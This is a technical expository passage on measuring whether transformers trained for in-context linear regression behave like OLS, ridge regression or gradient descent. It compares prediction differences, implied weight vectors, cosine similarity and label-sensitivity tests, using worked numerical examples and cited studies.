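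A small SPD can still be a large share of the remaining error. Wakayama and Suzuki also tested a mixture of three families of tasks. At the lowest noise level, their transformer had a mean squared error of 19.15 after one example, and the optimal predictor had 18.03. After five examples, the errors were 0.156 and 0.109. By subtraction, SPD fell from 1.12 to 0.05 but rose from 6% to 43% of the optimal predictor's error. Reporting that error next to SPD is therefore useful.

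### References that are not optimal

When the reference is not the best predictor for the test data, two models with the same loss can have different SPDs. In the earlier example of a model trained only on the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the best answer to the query (0, 1) is 0.76 and ridge gives 0.6. Suppose one model answers 0.6 and another answers 0.92. Both are 0.16 away from the best answer, so they have the same excess loss, but the squared difference from ridge is 0 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

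Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made this kind of comparison on a larger scale. They trained transformers on fixed sets of up to about a million 8-dimensional weight vectors, with up to 16 examples and noise of variance 0.25. They compared the transformers with the memorizing predictor, which has the lowest possible loss on the training vectors, and with ridge, which has the lowest possible loss on new vectors from the full normal distribution.

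With up to about 64 training vectors, the transformer's error on those vectors closely matched the memorizing predictor's, and the transformer did poorly on new vectors. With larger sets, it moved towards ridge. Raventós and colleagues then kept each set fixed and trained on two or four times as many sequences. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ vectors (about 16,000 and 33,000), the extra training moved predictions on the training vectors closer to the memorizing predictor and further from ridge. Above the threshold, it moved predictions closer to ridge, even on the training vectors, where ridge has a higher loss than the memorizing predictor.

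The identity cannot explain the result above the threshold, because a model approaching the lowest training loss would have moved away from ridge. The training loss alone would have shown only that the model had not reached the minimum, while the distance from ridge shows that it approached ridge instead.

Such a test requires the two reference predictors, ridge and the memorizing predictor, to make sufficiently different predictions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that ridge is approximately optimal for a large finite set of training vectors, so the two predictors become more alike as the set grows. They still differed near the threshold, where Raventós and colleagues found that the memorizing predictor did significantly worse than ridge on new tasks.

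Heavy noise can also make the reference algorithms give similar predictions. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) shows that one GD step with the best step size is nearly optimal when the noise is large. By the identity, its predictions then nearly equal those of ridge. This happens because, when λ is much larger than the entries of S, (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy is close to Xᵀy/λ, which is the result of a GD step from zero. A very noisy experiment therefore cannot separate the two algorithms by SPD. Reporting the SPD between the references, alongside their SPD from the model, would reveal this problem.

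If only the distribution of inputs changes at test time, ridge with λ = σ²/τ² remains optimal, because the best prediction depends on the inputs in the context and not on how likely they were. SPD from ridge is therefore still excess loss, but training did not minimise the loss on this new distribution, so a well-trained model may still have a high SPD.

If the noise or the weights change, SPD and excess loss no longer match. Suppose a model trained on noisy tasks receives the running dataset, whose labels are clean. If it still predicts like ridge with λ = 1, its SPD from ridge is 0 and its squared error is 0.2. If it predicts like OLS instead, its SPD from ridge is 0.2 and its squared error is 0.

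### What an average over contexts hides

The identity also holds for each context separately, because f\* is the mean of the label given that context and the query. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) gives this single-dataset version, and both terms vary between datasets. When the noise and each weight have variance 1, the lowest possible error on the running dataset is 1. If the second input repeated the first, (1, 0), the lowest possible error would be 1.33, because no example would give information about the second weight.

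The difference between two algorithms can vary much more. If the second input of the running dataset moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1), with the clean label 1.1, OLS still recovers the weights (1, 1), but ridge with λ = 1 now gives about (0.70, 0.04). The squared difference averaged over queries rises from 0.2 to 1.01. The two inputs are almost parallel, so the data only weakly constrain the second weight, and ridge shrinks it almost to zero.

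A mean SPD combines all such contexts in one number. A normalised mean of 0.01 could come from a model that differs from OLS by 0.01 on every context, or from one that matches OLS exactly on 99 contexts out of 100 and differs by 1 on the last. The first is a slightly inaccurate version of OLS everywhere, while the second follows a different rule in some circumstances. To tell them apart, a study should show the distribution over contexts alongside the mean, for example the median, the 95th percentile and the largest value. Plotting SPD against the smallest eigenvalue of S would show whether the disagreements come from nearly parallel inputs.

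Each value in that distribution should be an average over many queries. On the running dataset, the squared difference between the OLS and GD-step predictions averages 0.25, but half of all standard normal queries give less than 0.12, and one in twenty gives more than 0.96. With a single query per context, this variation between queries would mix with the variation between contexts.

Readers still need the distribution of errors when the mean has error bars. Panwar and colleagues, for example, average errors over 1,280 prompts and shade a 90% confidence interval. This interval shows how precisely the sample determines the mean, and it can be narrow even if the model fails badly on a few contexts. The sample may also miss these contexts. If one kind of context occurs on average once in 1,000 prompts, a test on 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none.

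Some contexts never occur in the test data. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the best predictor for squared loss is unique except on cases of probability zero. Suppose all training tasks are noise-free, and add a third example to the running dataset, the input (0, 1) with label 3. No weight vector fits all three labels, so no training task could have produced this context. OLS still gives the weights (0.33, 2.33), but a model with an SPD of exactly zero on the training distribution could predict something quite different here.

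An experimenter can build such contexts by hand and compare the answers. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) combines the two kinds of test for transformers that predict artificial sequences. It computes the Bayes-optimal prediction at each point in a sequence and checks whether these predictions account for both the transformer's loss and its response to controlled interventions.

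## Do the implied weight vectors agree?

SPD compares a model with an algorithm one query at a time. But a linear method uses the same weight vector for every query after a given context, so d numbers determine all its predictions for that context. If a trained transformer behaves like such a method, a single weight vector should describe its predictions too, even if the network doesn't store one. These implied weights can show how the model differs from an algorithm, for example whether its weights are too small or point in a different direction.

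Implied weights can also rule out several algorithms at once. Suppose the context contains only x1 = (1, 0) with its label. OLS, ridge and GD started from zero all set the second weight to 0, because the example carries no information about it. A model with implied weights of (0.9, 0.2) is therefore not running any of the three. It may have a positive second weight because that weight was usually positive in its training tasks.

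### Two ways to recover the weights

Akyürek and colleagues keep one context fixed, give the model many different queries after it, and fit a linear function to the answers by least squares. If the model answers a1, a2, ... to the queries q1, q2, ..., its implied weights are the vector w that minimises

Σ (ak − wᵀqk)².

This procedure does not use the true labels of the queries. Fu and colleagues use the same procedure, with many more queries than input dimensions, and draw the queries from the same distribution as the inputs in the context.

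Suppose a model is given the running dataset and predicts 0.8 for the query (1, 0), 0.6 for (0, 1) and 1.7 for (1, 1). The first two predictions give the weights (0.8, 0.6), exactly those of ridge with λ = 1. But a linear function with these weights would predict 1.4 for the third query. Least squares on all three predictions gives (0.9, 0.7), which misses each one by 0.1. Two queries are always enough to compute a weight vector in two dimensions, so only further queries can reveal that the model isn't linear.

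von Oswald and colleagues use calculus instead. The derivative of wᵀx with respect to x is w, so they differentiate the model's prediction with respect to the query. Standard software for training networks computes this derivative in one pass forwards and one pass backwards, with no fitting.

The two methods give the same weights if the model's answer is a linear function of the query. They also agree if the model adds a constant to every answer, as long as the queries average to zero and there are enough of them. For other models the weights can differ, because the derivative depends only on the model's answers near one query, while the fit depends on its answers across the whole range of queries. If the queries come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the fitted weights equal the average of the derivative over all queries, by Stein's lemma.

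A small ripple in the answers is enough to separate the two. Let a model respond to the running dataset with the function

f(a, b) = a + b + 0.1·sin(10a)

for a query (a, b). Its answers never differ from those of OLS by more than 0.1, and a fit to many standard normal queries gives the OLS weights (1, 1). The derivative is (1 + cos(10a), 1), so its first coordinate swings between 0 and 2. At the query (0, 1) it is (2, 1), which suggests that the model has doubled the first weight. Averaging the derivatives over many queries before comparing them with the algorithm's weights would remove the ripple. Averaging the differences afterwards would not.

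Researchers can avoid extracting the weights by training a model to output them, as Liu and colleagues did for their least squares problems. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) calls this task "in-context weight prediction". This approach doesn't help with a model that has only learned to predict labels.

### Is the model linear in the query?

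Every predictor has implied weights, even a nonlinear one, because least squares always returns a weight vector. For example, on the running dataset, the one-nearest-neighbour rule predicts 2 if the second coordinate of the query is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. For standard normal queries, its implied weights are (0, 0.35), but these account for only 6% of the mean square of its predictions. The weights also depend on the query distribution, and doubling the standard deviation of the queries changes them to (0, 0.19).

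Akyürek and colleagues point out that, for nonlinear predictors, comparing implied weights only compares the closest linear functions. A study that reports implied weights should therefore also report, for each context, how much of the model's answers the linear fit explains. In the example with three queries, the share is 99.2%, so the weights (0.9, 0.7) are a fair summary of that model. The weights (0, 0.35), however, give almost no information about the nearest-neighbour rule.

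With a single input variable, the simplest check is to plot the model's predictions alongside the OLS line. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) trained very small transformers, with two layers and linear attention, to fit straight lines with an intercept to 50 noisy examples. Hagiwara then kept one set of examples fixed and moved the query through 100 evenly spaced values from −3 to 3. The predictions lay close to the OLS line. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, widened the range to −4 to 4 and plotted predictions for two contexts, which also agreed closely with OLS.

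The follow-up also split the model's output into parts. One number, computed at the query's position in the last layer, supplied the slope of the line. The corresponding numbers at the 50 example positions added a constant that did not change with the query. So for those contexts the model behaved almost exactly like a linear function with an intercept, and a fit without an intercept would have counted the constant as nonlinearity.

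These plots are good evidence of linearity but weak evidence about which algorithm transformers learn on their own, because Hagiwara used OLS predictions as the training targets. Each paper also shows curves for only one of ten training runs. In the follow-up, the average squared difference from OLS was 0.000058 for the plotted run and 0.0032 for the worst. Hagiwara warns that problems may occur near the edges of the range, where the model saw few training inputs. Those inputs came from a standard normal distribution, so only about one in 370 lies beyond ±3.

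The follow-up reports a linear regression that predicts the model's output on 1,000 different prompts from nine quantities, such as the average label and the OLS slope times the query. Its R² of 0.99997 shows that the OLS formula describes the output across contexts. Because each prompt has only one query, the regression cannot show how the output changes with the query within any one context, so it does not test linearity in the query.

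Nobody can plot the whole function in 20 dimensions, but an experimenter can move the query along a straight line through the input space and check whether the answers change linearly. Repeating this in several directions would show where a poor linear fit comes from.

### Distance and cosine

Once both predictors have a weight vector, there are two common ways to compare them. Akyürek and colleagues use the squared distance, averaged over contexts, and call it the implicit linear weight difference (ILWD):

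ILWD(A, B) = E‖w_A − w_B‖².

For algorithms such as ridge, they insert the actual weights instead of fitting them. Fu and colleagues use the cosine similarity. Their similarity of induced weights (SimW) averages it over contexts of every length from 1 to n, and then over random sequences:

SimW(A, B) = E[(1/n)·Σ cos(w_A after t examples, w_B after t examples)], summed over t = 1, ..., n.

The running dataset gives the following values after both examples.

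| Pair | Cosine similarity | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| OLS and ridge, λ = 1 | 0.990 | 0.20 |
| OLS and one GD step, η = 1 | 0.981 | 0.25 |
| Ridge and one GD step | 0.998 | 0.65 |

Ridge and the GD step are the most similar pair by cosine and the least similar by distance. Their weight vectors, (0.8, 0.6) and (1.5, 1), point in nearly the same direction, but the GD vector is almost twice as long.

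SimW also includes the shorter contexts. After one example, OLS, ridge and a GD step from zero all produce a positive multiple of y1·x1, so every pair has a cosine of 1 whatever the data, and this context cannot separate the methods. Averaging over both context lengths raises the similarity to 0.995 between OLS and ridge and to 0.990 between OLS and the GD step. In 20 dimensions with 40 examples, the single-example context contributes only a fortieth of the average.

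### From weight differences to prediction differences

ILWD and SPD are closely related. To see how, fix a context and let f(x) be the model's answer to a query x. Let the queries have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. With unlimited queries, the linear fit gives the implied weights

ŵ = Σ⁻¹·E[x·f(x)].

Now split the answer into f(x) = ŵᵀx + r(x), where r(x) is the part that no linear function captures. From the formula for ŵ,

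E[x·r(x)] = E[x·f(x)] − Σŵ = 0.

If the algorithm answers wᵀx and Δw = ŵ − w, the two answers differ by Δwᵀx + r(x). Squaring this and averaging over queries gives

SPD = ΔwᵀΣΔw + E[r(x)²].

The cross term, 2·Δwᵀ·E[x·r(x)], is zero. For standard normal queries, Σ is the identity matrix, so the first term is the squared distance between the weights. On the running dataset, the nearest-neighbour rule has a squared weight distance of 1.42 from OLS and a nonlinear part of 1.80. These add up to its SPD of 3.22, so comparing only the weights would miss more than half of the disagreement.

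With clean labels, Akyürek and colleagues found that the ILWD and SPD between their transformer and OLS, after division by the dimension, were both below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Their queries were standard normal, so by this formula ILWD cannot be larger than SPD, apart from sampling error in the fit. The small ILWD therefore follows from the small SPD and is not independent confirmation. The difference between SPD and ILWD is more informative because it measures the nonlinear part of the transformer's answers, which must also have been below 0.01.

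When the queries vary more in some directions than in others, the effect of a weight error on the predictions depends on its direction. Suppose there are two dimensions and Σ has eigenvalues 100 and 1, with the first coordinate varying more. If the true weights are (1, 1), the mean square of the labels is 101. An error of 0.2 in either weight gives a squared weight distance of 0.04. In the first weight, that error produces a mean squared prediction error of 100·0.04 = 4, about 4% of the labels' mean square. In the second, it produces 0.04, or about 0.04%.

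Fu and colleagues ran part of their study on inputs of this kind, in 20 dimensions with ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1. On average, the ten low-variance directions contribute 10 of the 1,010 units of mean square in the labels. A model that ignored these directions would miss half of the squared length of the true weights, but its prediction error would be only about 1% of the labels' mean square.

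Gradient descent makes this kind of error when it stops early. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that S/n also has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and that the step size makes the first weight correct after one step. Each step then removes only 1% of the remaining error in the second weight. After 100 steps the weights are (1, 0.63). The SPD from OLS is 0.13, about 0.1% of the mean square of the labels, so the predictions of GD and OLS are very close even though GD's second weight is still more than a third below the OLS value.

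For inputs like these, it is therefore better to compare weights when separating algorithms, and predictions when judging how much the difference matters to a user. However, the weight in the low-variance direction is harder to measure. If the model's answers have a nonlinear part that acts like random noise in the fit, the uncertainty in an implied weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the queries in that direction, so this weight is ten times as uncertain for the same number of queries. Spreading the queries evenly in all directions would fix this, but they would then differ from the model's training inputs.

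### What the cosine hides

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, but ridge weights differ from OLS weights partly, and sometimes entirely, in length. Suppose the inputs in the context satisfy XᵀX = 40I, which is about what 40 standard normal examples give on average. Ridge with λ = 10 then multiplies every OLS weight by 40/(40 + 10) = 0.8. The cosine similarity is exactly 1, but the squared weight error is 0.2² = 4% of the squared length of the OLS weights. The cosine would also be 1 for any other positive λ, and for GD from zero with a step size below 1 after any number of steps, because GD moves straight towards the OLS solution on such a context.

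In real contexts the inputs vary unevenly, so the weight vectors can differ in direction as well as length. Rescaling removes only the part of the distance that comes from length. In the running dataset, multiplying the ridge weights by 1.4 brings them as close as possible to the OLS weights and lowers the squared distance from 0.20 to 0.04. Four fifths of the squared distance between ridge and OLS is therefore due to length. For the GD step, the best rescaling lowers the squared distance from 0.25 to 0.08.

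The part that remains after the best rescaling is always 1 − cos², as a share of the reference vector's squared length. This makes it possible to translate a cosine into an error:

| Cosine similarity | Smallest possible squared error after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 19% |
| 0.81 | 34% |

The last row is roughly what a single GD step achieves in the usual experimental setting. Take d = 20 dimensions, n = 40 examples, normally distributed inputs and weights, and no noise. OLS recovers the true weights w, and one GD step from zero gives (η/n)·Sw. The cosine between them is

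wᵀSw / (‖w‖·‖Sw‖).

The expected value of wᵀSw is nd = 800, that of ‖w‖² is d = 20, and that of ‖Sw‖² is nd(n + d + 1) = 48,800. Putting these into the formula gives 800/√(20·48,800) ≈ 0.81. The step size affects the error but not this number. Even the best single step size for all contexts, η = 0.66, leaves an expected squared error of 1 − 40/61, or 34%.

Here, a method with a cosine of 0.81 still leaves a third of the signal unexplained. By comparison, Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of 0.06% on the same scale after 40 examples.

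Fu and colleagues say they chose the cosine because the errors are usually small and the directions of the weights are meaningful. They add that Euclidean distance led to the same observations. The cosine is reasonable for their main use of SimW, which is to find how many steps of an iterative algorithm best match each layer of a transformer. It would be a poor choice for deciding between ridge and OLS on well-spread inputs, where their weight vectors differ mainly in length. Reporting the ratio of the lengths alongside the cosine would solve this problem.

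In some tasks, only the direction of the weight vector matters. If a label is just the sign of wᵀx, for example, doubling w doesn't change any label. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* therefore rescales the predicted weights to length 1 before measuring their distance from the true weights, which also have length 1. The squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so it contains the same information as the cosine.

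### A single attention layer and one step of gradient descent

In their best-known experiment, von Oswald and colleagues compared implied weights in about the simplest case possible. They trained one layer of linear attention, without softmax, on noise-free tasks with ten inputs in ten dimensions. Each training step used 2,048 new tasks, and they repeated the training with five random seeds. The layer's prediction is linear in the query, so its derivative with respect to the query is the same everywhere and gives the complete weight vector.

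The reference was a layer of the same kind, with parameters set by hand to perform one GD step from zero. Its step size came from a search for the lowest average loss on 10,000 tasks. Tuning matters because the trained layer can also adapt its effective step size to the tasks, and a badly chosen η would make the trained layer appear to run a different algorithm.

On 10,000 further tasks they then recorded three quantities and averaged each:

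- the size of the difference between the two predictions;
- the cosine similarity between the two derivatives;
- the length of the difference between the two derivatives.

By the end of training, the cosine was close to 1 and both differences were close to 0 over a wide range of training settings. The cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors, so it helps to report a distance as well. The difference in predictions adds little here because the layer has no nonlinear part. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and have variance 1/3, so the mean squared prediction difference is a third of the mean squared weight difference.

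Because the layer closely matches the GD step, it must be far from OLS. With ten noise-free examples in ten dimensions, OLS recovers the weights exactly, while one GD step with the best step size leaves about half of the mean square of the labels unexplained, by the same kind of calculation as for normal inputs.

The match may not be surprising. Fu and colleagues cite a proof by Mahankali and colleagues that one GD step minimises the training loss for a single layer of linear attention, so a well-trained layer should give nearly the same predictions as one GD step. The experiment confirms that ordinary training finds this solution. We can't infer from it what a deeper network would do, because a deeper network can do better than one GD step.

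Von Oswald and colleagues themselves note that two models with similar weights could still run different algorithms, and they added three tests.

They interpolated between the trained layer and the hand-built one by averaging their parameters, then measured the loss of the result. They first had to rescale the trained matrices, because a linear attention layer multiplies two matrices together, and doubling one while halving the other leaves the product unchanged. For example, the pairs (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) both multiply to 1, but their average, (1.5, 0.75), multiplies to 1.125. After rescaling, the averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and hand-built layers, and the trained matrices looked the same as the hand-built ones. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of outputs, because it compares the parameters that produce them.

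**Scaled inputs and weights.** They multiplied the inputs, or the true weights, by a factor α that was 1 during training. The trained layer, the hand-built layer and their average had the same loss at every scale. Scaling the inputs is the harder test. At α = 2, a step size tuned for α = 1 is four times too large, and the squared error of the GD step is about five times the mean square of the labels, by a calculation like the one above. Always answering 0 would do much better. The trained layer fails in the same way, which is more convincing evidence of agreement than shared success would be, since many methods could succeed. Scaling the true weights is a weaker test because the hand-built layer is linear in the labels, and if the trained layer is too, both losses must grow by a factor of α².

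**Repeated application.** They trained the layer for a single use but applied it many times in a row. Both the layer and the GD step quickly diverged. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, which amounts to a smaller step size, both lowered the loss steadily and equally for 50 steps. With other factors, GD was slightly more robust.

The measures also detect when the match gets worse. A layer with standard softmax attention and a single head could not reach the loss of the GD step, and its weights agreed less well. A second head improved both. In the trained two-head layer, the unwanted entries of the two heads' matrices almost cancelled, leaving something close to the hand-built solution. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the network, lowered accuracy and agreement. Training on a fixed set of 128 tasks also lowered both, while more than 2,048 tasks were enough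 for an almost perfect match.

The result for softmax attention matters most, because nearly all transformers in use have it. Akyürek and colleagues found something similar with a standard one-layer transformer. One GD step was the closest of their reference algorithms, but the fit was still not good. Deeper networks with linear attention also moved during training from plain gradient descent towards a faster variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++.

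### The same measures for classification

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, applied von Oswald and colleagues' three measures to a classification task. Each context contains 100 points on a sphere, 20 from each of five classes. Every class has a hidden centre, and a point belongs to the class with the nearest centre. The centres change from context to context, so the model must infer the classes from the examples. It outputs a probability for each class.

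They first trained a single layer of linear attention and compared it with one GD step on a linear classifier, starting from zero with a tuned step size. For both models, they calculated the derivative of each class probability with respect to the query. They then took the cosine similarity and the difference between the two models' derivatives for each class, and averaged over the five classes and 100 contexts. In five dimensions, the cosine approached 1 during training and the differences became small. The results were similar in 2, 3 and 10 dimensions.

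They also plotted the loss, the probability of the correct class and the spread of the probabilities for 512 individual contexts, with the layer's value on one axis and the algorithm's on the other. The points lay close to the diagonal. Even a few contexts with a large disagreement would be visible in these plots as points far from the diagonal.

Dragutinović and colleagues needed a different reference for softmax attention, which gives each example a weight that grows exponentially with its similarity to the query and makes the weights add up to 1. They show that this amounts to a GD step on a nonlinear transformation of the inputs, with a step size that shrinks when many examples lie near the query. The reference has two adjustable numbers, one for how quickly an example's influence falls with distance and one for the overall step size. With the best values found by a search, the reference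 matched the trained layer closely in five dimensions and slightly less well in ten, where they suspect that training had not finished.

We learn less about gradient descent from this second match than from the first. The reference is a softmax attention layer whose matrices have been reduced to two numbers. The close agreement shows that training produced a layer of this simple form, which is informative because the full matrices could have encoded many other rules. That form counts as gradient descent only if we accept a step size that changes with the query, which no standard version of the algorithm has.

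In classification, the derivative also changes from point to point, because probabilities are not linear in the query, so it is no longer a weight vector for the whole context. It shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With two classes and a score of z = wᵀx, the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and its derivative is p(1 − p)·w. This is a quarter of w at z = 0 but less than a twenty-thousandth of it at z = 10. The difference between two confident models' derivatives will therefore be small even if their weights have little in common. Comparing the scores instead of the probabilities would avoid this for the linear layer, whose scores are linear in the query.

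In two dimensions, the method failed for softmax attention. The trained layer put nearly all its attention on very few examples, which made the derivative numerically unstable, so Dragutinović and colleagues could not report the cosine or the difference between derivatives. A layer that attends to a single example behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule. Its prediction stays constant as the query moves, then jumps when another example becomes the closest. A linear fit to many queries would still return weights for such a model, but they would explain little of its behaviour, so comparing predictions directly is better.

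## Does the model react to changed inputs as the algorithm would?

The measures so far compare a model with an algorithm on unchanged contexts. An experimenter can also change the context, such as by altering one label or one input, reordering the examples or rescaling the labels, and check whether both predictions change by the same amount. This can distinguish methods that agree on the original context.

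### How much each label counts

Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, define label sensitivity as the derivative of the prediction with respect to one context label. For ridge regression it follows from the formula for the prediction at a query x_q, which is x_qᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Because Xᵀy is the sum of all the yi·xi, the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and the weight of yi is

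ai = x_qᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹xi.

Setting λ to 0 gives the OLS sensitivities when S has an inverse. For one GD step from zero, the weight is

ai = (η/n)·x_qᵀxi.

The matrix S contains every input in the context, so in ridge and OLS the effect of one label depends on the other examples' inputs. In a single GD step, a label's effect depends only on its own example's input, the query and the number of examples.

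For the query (0, 1) in the running dataset, x_qᵀS⁻¹ is (−1, 2). The two OLS sensitivities are its dot products with x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (1, 1), which are −1 and 1. The last column of the table gives the cosine between each method's pair of sensitivities and the OLS pair.

| Algorithm | Sensitivity to y1 | Sensitivity to y2 | Prediction | Prediction if y1 = 1.5 | Cosine with OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
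| OLS | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| One GD step, η = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

Raising y1 from 1 to 1.5 lowers the OLS prediction from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the GD step's prediction at 1. The first label gives the first weight and the second label gives the sum of both weights, so OLS predicts the second weight, y2 − y1. The GD step's prediction does not depend on y1 here because x1 is orthogonal to the query.

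After the change, OLS and ridge happen to agree at 0.5, although they differed by 0.4 before. Comparing all the sensitivities avoids such coincidences, but the cosine again doesn't measure differences in size. A second GD step brings in the other inputs and gives sensitivities of −0.25 and 0.5. These are 1.25 times those of ridge, so the cosine between two-step GD and ridge is 1.

Changing another example's input directly tests whether a model uses that input. If x2 moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5), the sensitivity of the OLS prediction to y1 doubles to −2, while the sensitivity of the GD step's prediction stays at 0.

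Sensitivities and implied weights both depend on the same matrix B. Each of these methods predicts x_qᵀBy, where B depends only on the inputs in the context. The implied weights, By, determine the prediction for every query given one set of labels, while the sensitivities, Bᵀx_q, determine it for every set of labels given one query.

### Rules that agree on all clean data

Label sensitivity can separate rules that no test on noise-free tasks could separate. Add a third example to the running dataset, the input (0, 1) with its true label 1. The query is also (0, 1), so a model could simply copy the third label. It could also ignore that label and subtract the first from the second. OLS combines all three:

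| Rule | Sensitivities to y1, y2, y3 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| OLS | −1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Copy the third label | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the first label from the second | −1, 1, 0 | 2 |

All three rules give the right answer for every weight vector, so their SPD is zero on noise-free tasks with these inputs, and training on such tasks does not favor OLS. With label noise of variance σ², each rule's squared error grows by σ² times the sum of its squared sensitivities. By the Gauss–Markov theorem, OLS has the smallest sum among all linear rules that are exact on noise-free data.

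A model trained on clean labels, like that of Garg and colleagues, may therefore succeed at its training task and yet respond differently from OLS when the labels change. That difference would still be evidence against the claim that the model runs OLS.

### Removing or replacing an example

Removing an example can have a very different effect from changing its label. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, cite a formula by Cook and Weisberg for OLS. The prediction with example i minus the prediction without it is

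ai·ri/(1 − hi).

Here ri is the residual, which is the label minus the fitted value. The leverage, hi = xiᵀS⁻¹xi, is the sensitivity of an example's fitted value to its own label. The formula also holds for ridge with a fixed penalty, with S + λI in place of S. In the running dataset with λ = 1, the first example has a sensitivity of −0.2, a residual of 0.2 and a leverage of 0.4. The difference is −0.2·0.2/0.6 = −0.067, so removing the example raises the prediction from 0.6 to 0.667.

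When OLS fits the examples exactly, removing one doesn't change its prediction, provided the remaining examples still determine the weights. In the three-example dataset, OLS predicts 1 with or without the third example, even though changing that example's label would shift the prediction by 2/3 as much. A deletion test on clean data therefore reveals little about how a model uses the labels.

Geertsema and Geertsema found the same problem in networks trained by changing their parameters. They raised the capped house prices in a housing dataset by 5% to 50% and retrained the network. Label sensitivities predicted the changes in the network's outputs with an R² of at least 0.98, while a standard influence measure based on the weight of each example reached at most 0.27.

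Deletion is more informative on real data, where residuals are not zero. In *TICDA*, Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026) studied tabular foundation models, which are transformers pretrained to predict a missing column from labelled rows in the context. They fitted ridge regression to a model's internal representations of the rows and used it to estimate the effect of removing each row. Across 38 classification datasets, the average rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.79 for TabDPT and 0.67 for TabICL.

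These scores estimate each row's influence on its own prediction. Measuring influence on a separate set of queries instead lowered the correlation for TabICL to 0.33. The internal representations also depend on the whole context, including the labels, so even a high correlation would not show that the model runs ridge regression on the original inputs.

Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Algorithms*, considered replacing one labelled example with another. They proved that a transformer with D layers and bounded parameters changes its prediction by at most

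(2/(2m − 1))·((1 + Γ)e^Γ)^D,

where m counts the examples plus the query and Γ limits the size of the attention parameters. With Γ = 1, 12 layers and 40 examples, the bound is about 16 million, for labels no larger than 1, so it says little about a network of that size. Their experiments were more informative and showed that predictions became more stable as the context grew.

That trend doesn't identify an algorithm, because each label also counts for less in OLS and GD as the context grows. The size of the sensitivities is more useful because it differs between the two. With 20 dimensions, 40 examples and standard normal inputs, the root mean square sensitivity to one label is about 0.16 for OLS and 0.07 for one GD step with the best step size.

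### Does one label change the weight of another?

In OLS, ridge with a fixed λ and GD with fixed steps, the prediction's sensitivity to each label depends only on the inputs, so changing y1 moves the prediction without changing its sensitivity to y2. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether five public tabular foundation models share this property by computing second derivatives, which measure how the sensitivity to one label changes when another label changes. They used four regression datasets, with 256 labelled rows in each context.

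The software around these models complicates the test because it subtracts the mean from the labels and divides them by their standard deviation before the network receives them. With three labels, the network only receives vectors whose entries sum to 0 and whose squared length is 3. Suppose a function computes a fixed weighted sum of the labels and adds ‖y‖² − 3. The added term is zero for every vector the network can receive, so it never affects a prediction. But its derivatives are not zero, so an ordinary derivative test would wrongly indicate that the weights depend on the labels.

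Nguyen and colleagues removed this artefact from the second derivatives, along with anything that could come from transforming each label separately and adding the results. On average, 63% of the squared corrected curvature remained, and at least 23% remained in every combination of model and dataset. They also tested untrained copies with random parameters on two of the datasets, and the share never exceeded 3.4%. So changing one label changes the weight of others in these models, and training greatly strengthens the effect.

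This rules out OLS, fixed ridge and fixed GD steps as exact descriptions of the five models, but not as approximations. With new labels drawn from the same task, a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights explained a median of 72% of the variation in the predictions.

An optimal learner can also have label-dependent weights. In the earlier example, where training uses only the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) with noise of variance 1, the best prediction for the query (0, 1) is tanh(y2 − 1). At y2 = 2, this is 0.76 and its sensitivity to y2 is 0.42. At y2 = 3, the sensitivity is only 0.07, because the label has already made (1, 1) almost certain. Tabular models train on many kinds of task, so the best predictor for them may well have label-dependent weights too. For a model trained only on linear tasks with normally distributed weights and noise of known variance, the best predictor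 is ridge, and label-dependent weights would depart from it.

### Moving an input

OLS, ridge and GD are linear in the labels but not all are linear in the context inputs. If the first input of the running dataset moves from (1, 0) to (1, δ) while both labels stay the same, the predictions for (0, 1) are:

| δ | OLS | Ridge, λ = 1 | One GD step, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.05 |
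| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.62 | 1.45 |

The OLS prediction is 1/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as the two inputs become equal, because two nearly identical inputs with different labels require very large weights. The ridge penalty keeps the prediction bounded, and the GD prediction rises by only δ/2. Moving one input towards another is therefore a good way to tell OLS from ridge.

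### Reordering the examples

OLS, ridge and full-batch GD, which uses all examples in every step, depend on the data only through sums over the examples, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. Methods that process one example at a time can give different results when the order changes. For example, an online version of GD could start from zero and correct half of the error on each example in the direction of its input. On the running dataset, it ends with the weights (1.25, 0.75) and predicts 0.75. In the reverse order, it ends with (1, 1) and predicts 1.

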